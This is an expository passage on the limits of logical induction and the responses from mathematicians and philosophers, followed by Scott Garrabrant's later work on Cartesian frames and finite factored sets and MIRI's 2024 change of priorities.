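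The thirteenth goal cannot be achieved. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim, and no counterexamples, should approach certainty about the claim. A logical inductor does not. For example, "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is the general claim that no proof from the Peano axioms, of any length, ends in a contradiction. If the claim is true, every instance of it is provable from the axioms, but by Gödel's theorem the general claim is not. It is therefore one of the sentences whose price has to stay away from $1.

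Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can approach beliefs that satisfy Gaifman's condition, avoid certainty about unproved claims, and are coherent even in a very weak sense. For this reason, no computable procedure can approximate the distribution that Marcus Hutter and others proposed the same year, though it is attractive in many ways. Any computable theory has to give something up, and logical induction gives up fairly little. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day n that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. It remains uncertain only about the claim that there is no contradiction with a proof of any length.

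The remaining four goals matter more for anyone who hopes to use the theory:

- **Efficiency.** The algorithm is hopelessly slow. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a limited subject area, very fast traders and approximate methods for finding prices, and said that only experiments could show whether this works.
- **Choosing what to think about.** One can't ask the algorithm to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. It has no means of steering its effort toward questions that bear on a decision.
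- **Reasoning about impossible cases.** Asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician would have said that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. Since the proof, anything at all follows, because the supposition is contradictory. A logical inductor may well give sensible answers before the proof arrives, but no theorem guarantees it.
- **Old evidence.** Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for a long time when Einstein's theory explained it, and they rightly counted this in the theory's favor. Logical inductors do get better at finding patterns in old data. But they find them by running through every efficient method in turn, which is not much of an account of how anyone invents a theory.

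The third of these matters in practice because a program choosing between actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one. Since the program is deterministic, it can take only one of them, so when it considers the others it is reasoning about something impossible.

A more general weakness is that the theorems don't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed in any way on finitely many days, even if every price is set to zero for the first billion days. So no finite record of prices can show whether a market meets the criterion. The criterion describes what a reasoner should tend toward, but it doesn't assure a user of a good probability by a given date.

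### Mathematicians and philosophers respond

Yuan's post appeared in September 2016 on the n-Category Café, a group blog read by mathematicians and philosophers. He was enthusiastic and hoped more mathematicians would take notice of the work. He speculated that it might clarify informal probabilistic arguments about conjectures, such as one by Boklan and Conway that there are no Fermat primes beyond those known.

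The philosopher David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was less satisfied. In his comments on the post by Yuan, he noted that the paper said little about directing thought toward a particular claim, and asked whether the most interesting question was what gives a mathematician a reasoned belief in a conjecture. He cited the topologist John Morgan, according to whom experts did not agree on whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. The evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, yet it persuaded them of both. Corfield thought that such judgments depend on analogy, and that a reasonably complete account of mathematical belief should include analogy.

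Mike Shulman, a mathematician, asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Benson-Tilsen replied that in a certain sense it can. Suppose an efficient program lists hard sentences φ₁, φ₂, … about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, … about another, and that φₙ and ψₙ are usually both true or both false. The market's prices for φₙ and ψₙ will eventually be close, except where the market has found something that predicts φₙ better than ψₙ does. Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists.

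Benson-Tilsen then argued more broadly that if mathematicians have some mental procedure for making creative leaps that turn out to be right, a polynomial-time algorithm could presumably use it to trade. The market's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. This follows if the procedure is efficient and the market runs long enough, but it does not answer Corfield, who wanted to know what the procedure is. A market could match the experts on Poincaré's conjecture because a trader on its list reasons as they do, and we still would not know how they reason. Yuan replied that these are separate questions. How people use analogy is probably a matter for cognitive science, while "Logical Induction" is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

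Corfield also gave an example of the old-evidence problem. Suppose you are 50% sure of a formula you have worked out for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but you did not know that your formula agreed with it. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and still got the ring right, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. You have learned a logical fact, which a logically omniscient reasoner would have known from the start.

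Others in the discussion pointed to related fields. Terence Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to model logical uncertainty with a "Bayesian" kind of complexity theory, which did not yet have a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which accounts for the resources that reasoning uses. Soares said he was hopeful that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and listed how to choose which computations to run as one of the open questions.

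In 2017 Garrabrant and colleagues presented a shorter version at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. It leaves out the proofs to save space, and it lists only the twelve goals that logical inductors meet, omitting the other five covered in the full paper. It adds that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". A price changes because a vast mixture of traders has shifted, and the theory provides no way to identify the reason. The authors left open whether someone could find a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

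### Are the final prices themselves rational?

A later objection is that a market would fail the logical induction criterion if, from the first day, it posted the prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit. One would expect those to be the best prices of all.

A simple trader shows why. In the limit, every claim about a digit of π has a price of exactly $0 or $1. On day n, the trader buys n · (1 − p) shares of the claim that digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7, where p is the claim's price. It buys nothing if the price is $1 and gets n shares for free if the price is $0. In the second case the claim is false, but the deductive process has not refuted it yet, so there is still a plausible world in which the shares are worth n dollars. The trader's plausible worth is never negative and has no upper limit, so by definition it exploits the market.

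The trader never collects any money, since each batch of shares becomes worthless when the refutation arrives. The market's only fault is that its prices reflected the answers before the deductive process reached them. No computer could post all of the limiting prices anyway, because the limit is not computable, even though each day's prices are. If it were, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and accept either the sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. This would produce a consistent, computable theory that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

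Demski found the result puzzling but far from damning. In unpublished work, which he credited mostly to Sam Eisenstat, he had looked at a weaker criterion that accepts constant prices of this kind. The two criteria differ for a market built for one particular deductive process. But as Demski recalled the theorem, which may need further technical assumptions, any single method that takes in proofs as they arrive and meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. Such a method can't rely on knowing the answers in advance, because it has to work whatever they are.

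He concluded that the paper should have focused on the universal version, because logical induction is interesting only as a method that can learn from any source of proofs. This criticism applies more to the definition than to the result, because the 2016 algorithm already meets the stricter requirement. It works with any deductive process and uses only the proofs that have arrived so far.

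## Garrabrant's later work: Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

A logical inductor has beliefs about itself, but it only sets prices. An agent also has to act, and its actions are part of the world it is reasoning about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the problems this causes.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a full model of it, and she is made of the same stuff, so she can alter herself. Her choice of action is also a fact about her environment. Embedded agency is the study of agents like Emmy, whereas the best formal theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei.

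Three years after the logical induction paper, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty among the open problems. They also asked how to combine it with decision theory, and a simple example shows why this is hard. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. The agent is a program that looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise.

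Given enough time, this agent takes the $5. Let P be the claim "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". A proof of P would make the agent take the $5. "I take the $10" would then be false, and since a false statement implies anything, P would be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds the proof and acts on it. Logical induction had left open this problem of reasoning about impossible cases.

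### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's next framework addresses a more basic question, what it means for an agent to have options. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each agent option a and environment option e to a world a · e in W. If the sets are finite, a frame is a table with a world in each cell. A frame includes no goals and no prediction of what the agent will do.

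Suppose an agent can check the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it if and only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it if and only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. The first two rows give the agent control over whether it carries the umbrella. It doesn't control the rain, since every row contains both a rainy world and a sunny one.

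Whether an agent observes a fact depends on which policies are available to it. The agent observes the fact if, for any two rows, some row matches the first in worlds where the fact is true and the second in worlds where it is false. This agent observes rain; the third row, for example, combines "take it" when it rains with "leave it" when it doesn't. Without the last two rows, the agent could still control the umbrella but could no longer observe the rain.

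No agent can both control and observe the same fact if the environment has at least one option. If the agent could observe whether it carries the umbrella, it would need a row for the policy "leave the umbrella if I am carrying it, and take it if I am not". Any world in this row would contradict the policy. The same argument works for any fact an agent controls.

These definitions have some odd consequences. A bystander with only one option observes everything, because it can follow every conditional policy by taking that option. If we add a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls whether it carries an umbrella, since it can't ensure that it carries one. It still counts as observing the meteor, because none of its options makes a difference in that column. Garrabrant accepts these results. In his framework, an input is whatever an agent's choices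 can depend on, which is not quite the usual sense of seeing something.

Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, and had worked out how to compare and combine them. A map from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. The options of the agent map forward and those of the environment map backward. With Daniel A. Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, Garrabrant presented part of the theory to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames* (2021), which gives the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway in different kinds of weather. If she discovers a third road, there is a map from her old table to her new one, because each old road still leads to the same result in the same weather.

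Such maps can be used to define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a corporation. Under this definition, a person who has made a commitment is a subagent of their earlier self, because the later self has fewer options. Other operations on Chu spaces swap the agent with the environment, or combine two agents into a team that can do whatever they could do together. The theory also has a version verified in HOL, a proof-checking system.

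Cartesian frames lacked a good account of time. Garrabrant had hoped to recover one from the structure of the tables, but he later wrote that the framework mostly failed at this.

### Finite factored sets

His next attempt drew on the work of Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer some causal relationships from statistics alone. Pearl represents causes as arrows between variables. Some patterns of dependence among three or more variables fit only certain arrangements of arrows, so data can sometimes reveal an arrow's direction. In his 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant called Pearl's approach the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein, but objected that it depends on someone having already divided the world into variables.

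Considering every possible variable at once might avoid this, but many of the variables would be functions of each other, which causal graphs handle badly. A graph should imply all the independences in the data (faithfulness) and no others (the Markov condition). Suppose Y depends on X, and X′ is an exact copy of X. Once we know X′, learning X gives us no more information about Y, so a faithful graph has no arrow between X and Y, and for the same reason none between X′ and Y. The graph therefore leaves Y unconnected to X and X′, even though Y depends on them.

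Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) replaces the graph with a way of writing a set as a product. It treats a variable on a finite set S as a partition, which divides S into groups, one for each value of the variable. A factorization of S is a collection of variables, each with more than one value, such that every way of choosing one value for each variable picks out exactly one element of S. For example, "small or large" and "even or odd" together factorize {0, 1, 2, 3}, because each combination, such as small and even, picks out exactly one number. The variables in a factorization are its factors, and S together with a factorization is a finite factored set.

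Three definitions follow:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X comes before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and strictly before if Y's history also contains something more.

Garrabrant illustrates these ideas with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbors. The factors are the starting states of the cells. The history of a cell after one step is the nine starting cells in and around its position, and after two steps it is a block of 25. The cell's state after one step counts as earlier than its state after two because the nine cells lie within the 25. Two cells far enough apart share no starting cells, so they are orthogonal. He compares a history to the past light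 cone of an event in physics.

Orthogonality has a close connection to probability. A probability distribution on a factored set is one in which the factors are independent, so the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. The main theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every such distribution. In symbols,

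P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z.

The definition of "orthogonal given Z" must account for how new information can link separate factors. If two coin tosses are independent, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other until we learn that they matched. A variable's conditional history therefore has to include any factors that the new information links to it. Given that the tosses matched, the history of each toss contains both factors, so the tosses are no longer orthogonal.

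To prove the theorem, Garrabrant assigns a polynomial to each event, with one variable for each value of each factor. If X and Y are independent given Z for every choice of probabilities, the two sides of the equation defining conditional independence must be the same polynomial. Splitting these polynomials into irreducible factors then shows that the conditional histories of X and Y given Z are disjoint.

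### What two variables can show

Let X and Y be two bits with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| X = 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The bits are dependent, since they agree 90% of the time. Pearl's method cannot determine from X and Y alone whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both.

Garrabrant considers a third variable, V, which records whether the bits differ. They differ 10% of the time whether X is 0 (0.06 out of 0.60) or 1 (0.04 out of 0.40), so X and V are independent. Y and V are not independent, because the bits differ about 7% of the time when Y is 0 and about 14% when Y is 1.

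The set of four outcomes has only four factorizations. Using X and Y as factors would make them independent, which they are not, and the same problem rules out Y and V. Using a single factor with four values would make the independence of X and V a coincidence. That leaves X and V as the factors. The history of X is then just X, while the history of Y contains both X and V, so X comes strictly before Y.

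The conclusion also holds if there are hidden factors that the four outcomes do not reveal. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of V. X and V are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors, and all of X's history is therefore in Y's. By the same reasoning, Y's history contains all of V's. V is not constant, so its history has at least one factor, which is in Y's history but not in X's.

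Someone using Pearl's method could get much the same answer by adding V as a third variable, since the pattern of dependence suggests arrows from X and V into Y. But they would have to think of adding V, whereas Garrabrant's framework treats it as a variable like X and Y from the start.

The inference assumes that independence in the data reflects the underlying structure and isn't a coincidence. We can produce the same table by choosing Y first, with a 42% chance of a 1, and then choosing X with suitable odds for each value of Y. But if we keep those odds and change the chance that Y is 1 to 50%, the bits differ in about 13% of cases when X is 0 and 7% when X is 1, so X and V are no longer independent. If X comes first and a separate random process decides whether Y will differ from it, X and V stay independent whatever the probabilities. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption.

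### Objections and replies

In a comment on the talk, the reader cousin_it described a case where this assumption fails. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median. Each is true of half the population, and this alone makes X and Y each independent of whether they differ, so the method would place each variable strictly before the other. Garrabrant replied that one should not normally apply the framework to probabilities of exactly one half, and that it might be possible to extend it to allow for such symmetries. The reply is reasonable, but it requires the user to know something about where the numbers came from. Real samples also show only approximate independence, so the user must judge when it is close enough.

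The same reader questioned whether the framework is about causes. Suppose Bob looks inside ten envelopes and then tells Alice what is in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on fewer envelopes, so by Garrabrant's definition it comes before Bob's, even though she got it from him. Paul Christiano agreed that "causal" was not quite the right word, though he thought the contents of three envelopes do seem to come before the contents of ten. Garrabrant said this was partly why he spoke of time rather than causality. Asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, he said, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," but suggested that anyone who learns Y will usually have learned enough to work out X along the way.

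His notion of time may be better understood as a measure of which facts are more basic. He makes a related point using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. We could describe it by its color, or by an invented property, "grue", that applies to green 0s and blue 1s. Color depends on one factor and grueness on two, so color comes first in his sense of time. This gives a formal reason to regard color as the more natural concept.

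Applying these ideas to data is harder. In 2021, nobody knew whether an algorithm could always take a list of which variables are orthogonal and decide if one variable must come before another. One could search through possible models, but there was no known limit on how large a model one would have to check.

The restriction to finite sets also matters, because a variable on an infinite set may have no history in the original sense. One example is whether an infinite series of coin tosses has finitely many heads. Any finite number of tosses can be ignored without changing the answer, but not all of them can, so there is no smallest set of tosses that settles the question. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the theory for measurable spaces, the general setting of modern probability, which includes infinite sets. It also shows that the new definitions agree with Pearl's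 when the variables come from a causal graph.

Factored space models, another reformulation from 2024, are meant for cases where the data are something like an image's pixels and the causes are the positions of objects in it. The positions are functions of the pixels, and coarser descriptions are functions of the positions. Causal graphs have trouble with this hierarchy for the same reason they have trouble with X and its copy, but factored spaces can represent every level at once.

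### Back to agents

Garrabrant was more interested in using factored sets to describe agents than in extracting them from data. In his 2021 paper, an agent can treat a fact as observed if its choice doesn't affect whether the fact is true and makes no difference to anything it cares about when the fact is false. The umbrella agent meets this test once we split it into a part that decides what to do in rain and a part that decides for sun, because the rain part has no effect when it is sunny.

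The test fails in a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks you for money. If it lands heads, they pay you, but only if they predicted that you would hand over the money on tails. Even after you see tails, you can't treat heads as irrelevant, because your way of choosing affects whether you would have been paid on heads.

Factored sets may also help with loops in decision-making. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced its interview with Garrabrant using the example of a chess player whose guess about her opponent's next move influences her own move, which then influences the opponent's. Garrabrant proposes treating the guess as a coarser version of the opponent's actual move. The guess can then come before her decision and the actual move after it, which removes the loop.

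One hope for factored sets was to use a logical inductor's probabilities to work out which mathematical facts depend on which others, an idea Garrabrant and his colleagues had considered soon after discovering logical induction. He came to think that this could not have worked with causal graphs, because so many mathematical statements determine each other. Factored sets avoid that difficulty but still have the problem with probabilities of one half. For example, a logical inductor would give each of the four combinations of even and odd for two distant digits of π a probability of about 25%. Whether the first digit is even is then independent of whether the second is even and, separately, of whether the two digits have the same parity, but those two facts together determine it. No factored set has this pattern of orthogonality, and Garrabrant expected such cases to come up often.

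In the 2021 talk he said he was about as excited about factored sets as he was about logical induction. His main motivation for both was to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which he thought required becoming less confused about what agents are. By 2024 MIRI no longer expected this kind of research to succeed in time. That January it announced that it would prioritize policy work and public communication, to seek an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations team, which had carried on this line of research.
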